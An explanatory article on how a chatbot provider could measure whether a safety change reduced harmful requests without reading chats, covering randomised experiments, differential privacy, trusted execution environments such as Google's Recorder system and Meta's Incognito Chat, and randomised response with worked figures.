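# Measuring whether a chatbot safety change reduced harmful requests without reading individual chats

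## What would the provider measure, and what does it mean to measure it privately?

To reduce harmful use, chatbot providers regularly make safety changes such as retraining the model to refuse more reliably, tightening a filter, or showing users a warning. They then want to know whether harmful use fell, and they usually find out by looking at people's conversations. With private measurement, the provider instead gives the new safeguard to a random half of a group of users and learns only a deliberately imprecise total for each half.

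The method combines two older techniques, randomised experiments and differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing facts about a population without exposing anyone in it. Researchers have published all the parts of the method, and technology companies have deployed some of them, but no chatbot provider has publicly reported using them together to judge a safety change.

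### Why the provider may not look

People at chatbot companies do read chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. Their job was to improve the model's answers, for instance by making them less sycophantic, not to count misuse. The contractors saw no usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

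Hiding the username doesn't always keep reviewers from learning about the user. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers could see a summary of the chatbot's "memories" of the user above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they might live. OpenAI says the model that strips out personal details can miss uncommon identifiers. Constantin also cited a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. The ruling does not forbid reading the data. The reports about reviewers led two ChatGPT users to file a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI had misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say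 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open consumer chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model's performance. Measuring a safeguard's effect fits only the last reason, if any, and users can opt out of that one. The chats of users who don't opt out are therefore a poor sample, because people who ask for harmful things have more reason than most to opt out.

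Some providers have made promises that rule out reading chats. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (May 2026) announced an Incognito Chat mode that processes messages in a secure environment Meta cannot see into. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a related promise to eligible business customers who connect their own software to its models. OpenAI keeps none of their prompts or responses, and its staff cannot review that content. The only exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report by law. The industry has not settled on this approach. Anthropic requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

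A promise of this kind raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system if even the company cannot see what users ask, as eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* pointed out about Meta's new mode. Part of the answer is that different safety tasks need different amounts of information. The provider must know which account it is suspending, but to learn whether a safety change worked, it needs two numbers, one for the people who got the change and one for those who did not.

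### The experiment

The provider can measure the effect of a safety change with a randomised experiment. It assigns each user at random to one of two arms, which run at the same time. Users in the treatment arm get the safety change, and users in the control arm keep the product as it was. Comparing the week before the change with the week after would be simpler but unreliable, because harmful requests also rise and fall for other reasons. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) may spread on a forum, or the provider may release a popular new feature on the same day. In a randomised experiment, such events affect both arms, so a difference between the arms that is too large to be due to chance must come from the safety change.

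Chen, Cormode and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Experiment Design under Distributed Differential Privacy*, worked out how to run such a test when the analyst may see only totals. They start from the standard model of cause and effect in statistics. Each user $i$ has two potential outcomes, $y_i(t)$ with the treatment and $y_i(c)$ without it. For $n$ users, the treatment effect is the average gap between the two:

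$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i(t)-y_i(c)\bigr)$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because each user is in only one arm and so reveals only one of the two outcomes. But random assignment makes each arm a fair sample of the whole group, so the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$.

The outcome for each user is 1 if they make at least one request in the week that a classifier labels harmful, and 0 otherwise. Its average over an arm is the harmful-request rate, the share of users who made such a request. Counting users rather than harmful messages caps each person's contribution at 1, and the privacy guarantee needs a cap of this sort. It also prevents one user with 400 harmful prompts from weighing as much as 400 people who each sent one. The drawback is that the rate doesn't change if the safety change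 reduces a user's harmful prompts without eliminating them, even if they fall from 400 to five.

### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A safeguard can change what people ask for without changing what the model gives them, or the reverse. Suppose the provider retrains its model to refuse questions about making nerve agents. People in both arms of the experiment may keep asking those questions at the same rate, while those in the treatment arm get far fewer useful replies. If the provider counted only requests, it would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had failed.

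Other safeguards aim to change users' behaviour. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings and temporary access pauses to ChatGPT as part of its work against online child sexual abuse, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*. For a safeguard like that, the provider would naturally count the people who make harmful requests. Better refusals might also lower that number, if users learn that asking is pointless, but that effect is indirect and probably slow. Refusals can also temporarily increase the number of messages, because someone who got an answer from the old model on the first try may now rephrase the question ten times.

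If the warning appears only after a harmful request, a user who triggers it on Monday already counts as a 1 for that week, whatever the warning achieves. The warning's effect can show up only in later weeks, so the provider has to keep the same people in the same arms for longer than one week, or it will measure almost none of that effect.

### A running example

The figures below are invented for illustration. Their size is realistic, since OpenAI has published weekly rates of similar magnitude for some sensitive kinds of conversation.

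Each arm has 1,000,000 users. In one week, 1,500 people in the control arm make at least one harmful request, a rate of 0.15%. In the treatment arm, 1,200 people do, a rate of 0.12%. The estimated treatment effect is a fall of 0.030 percentage points, or a fifth of the control rate.

Chance alone would produce some gap between the arms even if the safety change did nothing. The standard error is a measure of how large such accidental gaps tend to be. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance depends only on the rate $p$ and equals $p(1-p)$, so the standard error of the difference is

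$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0015\times 0.9985}{1{,}000{,}000}+\frac{0.0012\times 0.9988}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.000052,$$

or 0.0052 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, because a normal (bell-shaped) distribution has 95% of its mass within that distance of its centre. Here 1.96 × 0.0052 is about 0.010, which gives

$$0.030 \pm 0.010 \text{ percentage points.}$$

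If the provider repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals built this way would contain the true effect. This one runs from 0.020 to 0.040. Zero lies well outside it, so the provider can be confident that the rate fell, though much less sure by how much. The fall could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 27% of the control rate.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size, meaning that the interval excludes zero. With a million users per arm and a true fall of 0.030 points, the power is above 99.9%. With 100,000 per arm and the same rates, it drops to about 45%, so the provider would miss a real fall of one fifth more often than it detected it. It would expect 150 harmful requesters in one arm and 120 in the other, and an interval of ±0.032 points around the estimate, a margin larger than the effect. Any experiment on rare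 events has this problem, private or not, because nearly all the information comes from the few people who do the rare thing, such as the 2,700 harmful requesters among two million users in the larger experiment.

Privacy noise adds a second source of uncertainty to the first, and the interval widens accordingly.

### Differential privacy

The noise is necessary because exact totals can reveal information about individuals when somebody compares them, even if the totals name nobody and the provider never reads a chat. Suppose one user in the treatment arm asks the provider to delete their data, and the provider recalculates the week's total. If it drops from 1,200 to 1,199, that user made a harmful request. Chen and colleagues point out that adding up reports securely, so that nobody sees the individual ones, provides no provable privacy guarantee by itself.

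Differential privacy closes this gap by making the released figure partly random. Let $M$ be the procedure that turns the users' data into a published result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be any two data sets that differ in one user's data, for example with a 1 in place of a 0. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

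In words, the provider would have been almost as likely to publish the same result if any one person had behaved differently. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. At $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, the result cannot depend on anybody's data, so it is perfectly private but useless as a measurement. Larger values let the result depend more on each person's data and require less noise.

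In the running example, the provider could achieve $\varepsilon = 1$ by adding to the treatment arm's count a random number from a Laplace distribution of scale 1. This distribution peaks at zero, and its height falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.72, with every step of one away from the peak. The noise usually shifts the count by only a user or two. In the worst case, an observer who sees the published figure of 1,204 already knows the data of everyone in the arm except one person. Of the others, 1,199 made harmful requests. If the last person made no harmful request, the true count is 1,199 and the noise was +5. If that person did make one, the true count is 1,200 and the noise was +4. Noise of +4 is $e$ times as likely as noise of +5, so seeing the figure multiplies the observer's odds that the person made a harmful request by 2.72. No published figure could multiply or divide those odds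 by more.

The observer's final belief depends on what they believed before. The privacy guarantee limits how far the odds can move, and the table gives the highest probability the observer could reach when $\delta$ is zero.

| ε | Most the odds can grow | Observer who began at 0.15% | Observer who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 0.17% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 0.41% | 73% |
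| 3 | 20 times | 2.9% | 95% |
| 5 | 148 times | 18% | 99.3% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, someone who knew only the general rate of harmful requests would still think it very unlikely that a particular user had made one. Someone who already thought there was a 50% chance could become noticeably more suspicious, though far from certain. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the formal guarantee is weak for anyone already under suspicion. Because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, raising it from 1 to 5 weakens the guarantee by much more than a factor of five.

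The second number, $\delta$ (delta), is an allowance for results that break the $\varepsilon$ limit. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of users. A procedure that picked one of the two million users at random and published that person's data in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta$ equal to one in two million, even though it clearly wouldn't be private.

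Each user belongs to only one arm, so a change in one person's data can affect only one of the two totals. This lets Chen and colleagues publish figures for both arms with the same privacy loss as publishing figures for one.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy. A Tutorial on Algorithmic Techniques*, Dwork describes differential privacy as a data holder's promise to each person in the data that letting a study use their records will neither harm nor benefit them, whatever other information is available. This is slightly idealised for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, as the table shows. The promise covers the effects of taking part, not the effects of the study's findings. If the experiment leads the provider to apply a stricter filter to every account, users will be affected, but they would have been affected just the same if any one of them had stayed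 out.

The guarantee covers only what the procedure publishes, so a provider could release well-protected totals and still keep every chat in a readable log. Outsiders also seek access to such logs. In a copyright suit brought by newspapers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI was contesting the order when Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* appeared.

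The strength of the privacy protection also depends on what counts as one user's data. If the provider defines it as the data from one account, a person who runs ten accounts at $\varepsilon = 1$ each is protected only at $\varepsilon = 10$, which is very little protection. If the provider defines it as one week of data from one account, the protection weakens with each additional week the provider measures.

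For these reasons, saying that a system "uses differential privacy" conveys little unless the provider states its $\varepsilon$, its $\delta$ and what they protect. The US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge privacy claims, such as a software vendor's guarantee that nobody can ever be re-identified from a database.

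### Who adds the noise

The definition specifies how random the published result must be, but not where the randomness comes from. In central differential privacy, a trusted party holds everyone's true data and adds noise only to the totals it releases. In local differential privacy, each user's device randomises its report before sending it, so every report is private by itself. In distributed differential privacy, each device adds a little noise to its report, and a protocol called secure aggregation lets the provider learn only the sum of the reports.

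The Laplace example above used the central approach, which loses by far the least accuracy, since an error of a user or two hardly matters next to a difference of 300. But it requires somebody to hold a list of which users made harmful requests, and a provider that has promised not to look would have trouble justifying such a list even if it never opened a chat. The local approach doesn't require trusting anyone with that list, but Chen and colleagues note that it adds much more noise to the total, which could hide an effect of only 0.030 percentage points. They chose the distributed approach as a compromise. All three approaches start with a 0 or a 1 for each user, and a person or program has to read the request to decide which.

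## Who recognises a harmful request if the provider may not read it?

A hosted chatbot runs on the provider's servers, which must process a user's message to answer it. Ordinary web encryption protects the message only until the server decrypts it. Adding noise to the totals therefore does not hide the chats themselves. Whether the provider can read the chats depends on how it runs the chatbot.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on text without decrypting it, so that only the user, who holds the key, can read the result. It is much too slow for a chatbot. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on running language models confidentially, cites a system called THOR that produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second with this method, so an answer of 300 tokens would take 25 minutes. Another system, SPRINT, has several parties compute the answer jointly and adds differential privacy, but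 its operator must first fine-tune the model. In practice, then, some machine has to handle the request in readable form, and the user's privacy depends on who can look inside that machine.

### Three places to run the classifier

The harm classifier labels a request as harmful or not. It can run over ordinary server logs, on the user's device, or inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that runs known code and keeps the machine's operator from seeing the data. The table compares what the provider could see if it decided to look, or if a court ordered it to.

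| Where the classifier runs | What the provider could technically see | What prevents it from seeing more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server logs | Every prompt, reply and label | Contracts, internal rules and access controls |
| The user's device | The device's report, plus every chat if the chatbot runs on ordinary servers | The classifier's copy of the text stays on the device |
| A TEE | Encrypted text and the released totals | The hardware and the published code, if neither has a flaw |

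Most chatbot services keep ordinary logs. OpenAI's *Your data*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes abuse-monitoring logs that can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers. OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated tools look for signs of misuse, and trained staff then assess the flagged accounts and conversations in context. A provider with logs like these already has most of what the experiment needs. It could write a program that counts the users in each arm with at least one flagged request, adds noise to the two counts and reports only the results. However, only rules would stop the provider's staff from reading the logs.

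Strict rules about logs help less than they might seem to, because the exceptions tend to cover the chats the experiment is about. Anthropic's 30-day limit for business customers, for example, does not apply to data that its automated safety systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. Providers can also change their rules. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review content that its classifiers flag.

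OpenAI has also begun to replace some of these rules with technical limits. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for business customers that searches for misuse across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that the customer controls. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI sees the category and severity of the alert but none of the content. Although this resembles a private measurement, each alert has to identify a particular customer because OpenAI uses it to decide whether to act against somebody.

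If the classifier runs on the user's device, the device can label the text itself and report only a 0 or a 1. Google plans something similar for SafetyCore, the Android service behind on-device features that protect people from unwanted content. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google's engineers will use aggregate statistics to learn how well SafetyCore's classifiers perform, while the content stays on the phone.

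Chatbot requests are harder for a small model to classify. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the limits of on-device models reduce the quality of classification, and that running them can slow the device down. A question about a poison may come from a nursing student or a poisoner, and the difference may show only in what the person asked earlier. OpenAI analyses interactions together because, it says, harmful intentions often become clear only across several of them. To do the same, a phone would have to run a capable model over long stretches of conversation. Many people also use chatbots in a web browser, where the provider would first have to send the classifier to their computer. A classifier with four billion parameters would take up about two gigabytes even when compressed. Anyone who wanted to evade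 it could also try out rephrasings on their own computer until one passed, without the provider noticing.

An on-device classifier, even a perfect one, keeps the provider from seeing a request only if the chatbot also runs on the device or inside a TEE. Otherwise, to get an answer, the user still has to send the request to a server where the provider can read it.

A TEE can run a larger model than a phone can, on a machine the provider owns but cannot look into. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk at a June 2026 conference, Tandon listed three properties that make this possible. The data in a running program stays secret even from the system's operator, the operator cannot alter what the program does, and a user's device can obtain cryptographic proof, called attestation, of which program is running. To produce this proof, the processor computes a fingerprint of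 the exact software inside the TEE and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending anything, the device can check that the fingerprint matches code the provider has published.

### How Google's system works

In October 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) announced a Google system that uses a language model inside a TEE to answer questions about people's private text and releases only noisy totals. Cheu and colleagues set out the technical design, which assumes that the company running the system may try to spy on users or interfere with the processing. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Google had already used the underlying technology in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to find new words that many people type, without exposing uncommon private ones.

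The user's device first selects some text and fetches an encryption key from a key management service, a program that runs in its own TEE. The device checks that the key comes from that program and that the program's fingerprint appears in a public transparency log, a tamper-resistant list that anyone can monitor. It then encrypts the text and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may decrypt the upload, the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ they must use, and how many times the upload may contribute to a result. The device also checks that the policy is in the log, which prevents Google from showing auditors one policy while giving a different one to a phone it wants to spy on.

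The encrypted upload can then wait in ordinary storage, and the phone can go offline. When a processing program requests the decryption key, the key service checks the program's fingerprint against the access policy and releases the key only if they match. Ordinary Google software moves the files from one TEE to the next but never holds the keys. The key service also records which uploads have already contributed to a result. It keeps this record in the same protected memory as the keys, so an operator who wiped the record to run extra queries would also destroy the keys.

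Inside the next TEE, a model from Google's open Gemma family answers a fixed question about the upload, such as what its topic is. The model handles one upload at a time, and the software resets the model's internal state after each one, so one person's text can't affect how the model classifies another's.

The answers then go to a program that limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the answers in each category and applies the noise. Several machines can share the counting and send their encrypted partial counts to a machine that merges them and adds the noise. Before the key service releases the key to the final result, it updates its record of which uploads have been used. Google's analyst receives a histogram, a list of categories with a noisy count for each.

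Google can change the question without asking devices to approve a new access policy, because the privacy guarantee comes from the counting and the noise. Suppose an analyst asked whether a text mentions a particular insurance policy number. At most one person's upload would produce a "yes", so the true count would be 0 or 1, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the noise makes those two cases hard to tell apart. The drawback is that users cannot learn from the access policy what Google is asking about their text, although they can verify how Google protects the totals.

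The encryption keys expire after a set time, and the key service then erases them so that nobody can decrypt the old uploads. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify that the service erases the keys on schedule, because a TEE has no easy access to a trusted clock.

### The Recorder deployment

Google used the system in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording notes to themselves, reminders, business meetings or something else. The system takes a subset of transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, sorts the transcripts by topic on AMD processors that use SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for TEEs. Google published an example of the resulting histogram with $\varepsilon = 1$. Lagzdin and Ramage say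 the privacy guarantee applies to each user, although Cheu and colleagues describe it as protecting a single upload.

Lagzdin and Ramage also suggest that a model inside the TEE could grade the summaries Recorder writes, so that developers learn how accurate they are on real recordings. This use is closer to evaluating a safeguard. A chatbot provider could grade the chatbot's replies in the same way, and so measure how often users receive harmful answers as well as how often they ask for them.

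The system had not grown much by June 2026. Recorder was the only application Tandon presented, and Google's production workloads still used only ordinary processors and Gemma 3 4B. One batch could handle on the order of 100,000 inputs. Tandon said speed and memory were significant obstacles to larger workloads and to models of more than 20 billion parameters. Google hopes to overcome these obstacles with specialised AI chips, namely NVIDIA's H100 and Google's own TPUs.

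### From topics to harmful requests

Google has not reported using the system to count harmful requests or to compare the arms of an experiment. The following adaptation is hypothetical, though it would need few software changes.

The provider would replace the question about topics with one about harm, such as "Does this text contain a request that breaks the following rules?", and allow only "yes" or "no" as answers. Each device would add its user's arm to the encrypted upload as a second column. The system would then count the uploads for every combination of arm and answer. In the running example, with one upload for each user, the counts before noise would be:

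| Arm | Harmful request | No harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| Treatment | 1,200 | 998,800 |

If one person's answer changed from "no" to "yes", one count would fall by one and the count next to it would rise by one. Adding Laplace noise of scale 2 to each count is enough to hide this change at $\varepsilon = 1$, and it usually shifts a count by only a few users.

Two million uploads would fill about 20 batches of the size Tandon described. If the provider added separate noise to each batch, $\varepsilon$ would still be 1, because each upload would be in only one batch. The errors would partly cancel when the provider summed the batches, leaving a typical error of about 13 users in each count, which is still small next to a difference of 300.

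When a system like this has to discover the categories itself, it withholds the rarest ones, because a category's appearance could expose the one person in it. Tandon illustrated this with an imaginary recording about an encounter with aliens. Harmful requests are rare too, but the provider knows all four combinations of arm and answer in advance. Cheu and colleagues' system lets an analyst list such categories beforehand, so that it doesn't have to discover them.

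Matching the uploads to the outcome would be harder, because the experiment measures whether a person made at least one harmful request in a week, whereas Google's system labels one upload at a time. A device could save up the week's requests and send them together, but the model might then have to process hundreds of messages at once. Alternatively, the system could label the uploads separately and combine each user's labels inside the TEE. In 2025 Cheu and colleagues were adding a feature that would make this possible, using an identifier in the encrypted part of each upload.

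The model's small size is another weakness. Cheu and colleagues moved the classification off the phone partly because small models are limited, yet Gemma 3 4B is small enough to run on a good phone. For now, the TEE mainly saves the phone from having to run the model. To distinguish the poisoner from the nursing student, a provider would probably need a larger model, particularly because with a harmful-request rate of 0.15%, even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there are harmful requests.

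### What users would have to trust

Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's manufacturer is independent of the company running the system and does not collude with it. A dishonest manufacturer could sign a false fingerprint, and the phone would send its data to an unapproved program. The assumption is reasonable when AMD makes the chip and Google runs the service. It would be weaker if Google moved the classifier to TPUs, which it designs itself.

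The protection also depends on how well people examine the published code. Anyone can compile Google's source code and check that it produces the fingerprint in the transparency log, but this shows only which program handled the data, not whether the program has flaws. New versions need examining too. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved problems for designs of this kind in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

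The most serious technical weakness is leakage through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as the length of its encrypted data, the time a step takes or its pattern of memory use. Suppose the classifier wrote a one-word answer for a harmless text and a short explanation for a harmful one. An operator who could time each answer would learn many of the labels without decrypting anything. A provider could prevent this leak by making every answer take the same time, but other leaks are harder to find. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet protect against side channels, and a footnote on one of Tandon's slides qualified the promise of confidentiality with the words "known attacks on current hardware".

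Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep discovering such vulnerabilities. Their solution, which Google plans to use for SafetyCore, adds a layer of cryptography so that individual reports never appear in readable form on a server, even inside the TEE. This works because the server only has to add up the reports. For a chatbot, the same method would protect the label a classifier assigns to a user's request, but not the request itself. The classifier has to process its input in readable form, which SafetyCore does on the phone.

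Users don't have to trust the operator not to tamper with the other uploads. A malicious operator could fill a batch with invented users whose answers it already knew, add one real person and subtract the invented answers from the total. The noise would still hide the real person's answer.

### Chatbots that run inside a TEE

Transcripts in Google's Recorder app start out on the user's phone, so encrypting them before they leave can keep Google from seeing them. With a hosted chatbot, the provider's servers already have the request, so sending a copy to a trusted execution environment (TEE) for counting would protect only that copy. The provider could still read the original unless it ran the chatbot itself inside a TEE, which is known as confidential inference.

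Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI models for its devices on servers that Apple cannot see into. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all have such systems in production, but warns that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and any abuse-monitoring system, among others. Apple designs the chips in its own servers, so the independence that Cheu and colleagues assume does not hold there.

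Meta's version is the most relevant to chatbots. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) described a TEE-based system for the app's AI features, and in May 2026 the company built its Incognito Chat mode on it. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, a legal analysis, calls the protection "architectural rather than contractual" and considers the launch the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years.

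Outsiders have had trouble confirming that protection. Meta says anyone outside the company can check its system through public transparency logs, but in May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of those logs and found that 30 had never moved past their initial state and the other 10 had not been set up. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* concludes that the finding casts doubt on whether the verification was working at the time but does not show that Meta could read the chats.

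Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* presents TEEChat, a prototype that runs on NVIDIA H100 chips and AMD processors. Unmodified standard software ran 1.87 times slower inside the TEE. After optimisation, the added delay was about 1% for models with more than 30 billion parameters.

Other providers have moved more slowly. Anthropic has explored using a small trusted program to decrypt a request and pass it to the AI chip, a workaround for chips that do not fully support confidential computing. During its dispute with the New York Times over user chats, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that nobody else, including OpenAI, could read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases might reach a small team of human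 reviewers. Existing features make this difficult. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT's long-term memory, for example, requires OpenAI to keep access to user data.

If the chatbot already runs inside a TEE, the harm classifier can run there too, so the request doesn't have to be copied elsewhere.

A weekly outcome is still hard to record in a mode like Incognito Chat, where conversations disappear by default. When a user returns on Friday, the TEE may have no record that the same person made a harmful request on Monday. The provider could have the TEE send each label back to the user's app, which would store a single digit for the week. The app would set the digit to 0 at the start of the week, change it to 1 after the first harmful request, and report it once when the week ended. The digit reveals far less than a week of chats, but a 1 still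 marks its sender as someone who made a harmful request, so the app cannot send it to the provider as it is.

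## What happens if each user's report is randomised before it is sent?

At the end of the week, the app holds a 1 if its user made a harmful request and a 0 if not. The app can protect the user's privacy by sometimes sending the wrong digit. The provider then can't rely on any single report, but it knows how often apps send the wrong digit, so it can correct the total. Statisticians call this method randomised response, and it is four decades older than differential privacy.

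### A survey method from 1965

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed the method for interviews on embarrassing subjects, where people often refuse to answer or lie. The interviewer hands the respondent a spinner that points to A with a known probability and otherwise to B. The respondent, who belongs to either group A or group B, spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" could therefore come from a member of either group. A device would run a version that Warner noted has the same statistics, in which respondents name their group, truthfully with a fixed probability and falsely otherwise.

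The noise was worth accepting because randomising could make people answer more honestly. In one of Warner's examples, 60% of the population belongs to group A, and a tenth of its members deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and a spinner that points to A 70% of the time, the mean squared error is only 40% of the error from asking directly, provided everyone answers truthfully when using the spinner. A chatbot provider gains much less because a classifier sets the digit, so users have no question to answer falsely. Randomising might persuade some people not to opt out, but otherwise privacy is the only benefit the provider gets in exchange for the noise.

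### Why the report is private

Let $x$ be the true digit and $z$ the digit the device sends. The device sends the truth with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ these are about 73% and 27%. To prove that the report is private, compare how likely each possible report is under the two possible truths:

$$\frac{\Pr[z=1\mid x=1]}{\Pr[z=1\mid x=0]}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})}=e^{\varepsilon},$$

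$$\frac{\Pr[z=0\mid x=1]}{\Pr[z=0\mid x=0]}=\frac{1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})}{e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})}=e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

Both ratios and their inverses are at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This bound is the definition of differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, applied to a data set of one person, so each report is $\varepsilon$-locally differentially private.

In the running example, a report of 1 from the control arm raises the probability that its sender made a harmful request only from 0.15% to 0.41%, because nearly all the 1s come from people who made no harmful requests.

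The guarantee covers everything the user typed that week, because the app reduces it all to one digit before adding the noise. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) uses the term "user-level" for protection of all of a person's data points together. However, the guarantee covers only one report, and it weakens if the same user sends a fresh one every week.

The privacy guarantee of randomised reports doesn't depend on the hardware that receives them, unlike that of a trusted execution environment. It would hold even if the provider kept every report forever or a court ordered it to hand them over. Users do have to trust that the provider's app randomises reports as claimed. Because each report is always 0 or 1, the method also avoids a flaw that can affect Laplace noise. Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2022), in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private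 confidence sets*, point out that the way computers store decimal numbers can leak information about the true value to which such noise was added.

### Recovering the rate

Write $q$ for the probability that a device sends the truth and $p$ for the harmful-request rate. A report of 1 comes either from a user with a true 1 whose device was truthful, or from a user with a true 0 whose device was not. The expected share of 1s among the reports is therefore

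$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)=(1-q)+(2q-1)p.$$

The provider observes the actual share, $\bar z$, and solves for the rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{\bar z-(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the divisor $2q-1$ is 0.46, so an analyst who compared the raw shares in the two arms without dividing by it would expect a fall of 0.014 percentage points when the true fall was 0.030.

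Dividing by 0.46 also magnifies the random error. For a single report, the variance before the correction is $q(1-q)+(2q-1)^2p(1-p)$. Dividing by $(2q-1)^2$ and substituting the formula for $q$ gives the variance per user:

$$p(1-p)+\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}.$$

The first term is the ordinary sampling variance, which an experiment without privacy would also have. The second comes from randomising the reports. Warner had already split the variance into a part due to sampling and a part due to "the random device".

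The second term doesn't contain $p$, so it does not shrink when harmful requests are rare. Almost every device then holds a 0, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ each of these has a 27% chance of reporting a 1, so the number of false 1s varies by chance. In one of Warner's examples, half the population has the trait and respondents tell the truth 75% of the time. That survey needs four times as many people as one with direct, honest answers to be equally precise. If only 0.15% of the population had the trait, it would need about 500 times as many.

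### The running example at ε = 1

The table shows what the provider can expect to receive from a million users in each arm.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Users who made a harmful request | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Those users whose devices report 1 | 1,097 | 877 |
| Other users whose devices report 1 | 268,538 | 268,619 |
| All reports of 1 | 269,635 | 269,496 |

Randomisation has reduced the real difference of 300 people to a difference of 139 reports. By chance alone, each arm's total typically varies by about 444 reports, and the difference between the two totals by about 628.

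In terms of the variance formula, the noise term is 0.92 per user and the sampling term about 0.0015 in the control arm. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the harmful-request rate is

$$0.030\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.922+0.922}{1{,}000{,}000}}\times100\approx0.030\pm0.27\text{ percentage points.}$$

Privacy noise widens the margin of error from 0.010 points to about 0.27, nearly nine times the effect the provider is looking for. The interval runs from a fall of 0.30 points to a rise of 0.24, so the data would be consistent with a safety change that eliminated harmful requests and with one that more than doubled them.

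The experiment's power falls from above 99.9% to about 5.6%. A safety change with no effect would produce a "significant" result 5% of the time, so the experiment is almost useless as a test. About a quarter of the significant results would wrongly show a rise in harmful requests.

The estimated rates can also fall below 0 or above 1. Here, with a million users in the control arm, the estimated harmful-request rate would be negative about 6% of the time, although Warner considered such impossible estimates a remote possibility in large samples.

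Each of a million devices now adds its own noise, so the typical error in an arm's estimated count is 960 users, compared with one or two under central differential privacy. Many of these errors cancel, but the total error still grows with the square root of the number of users.

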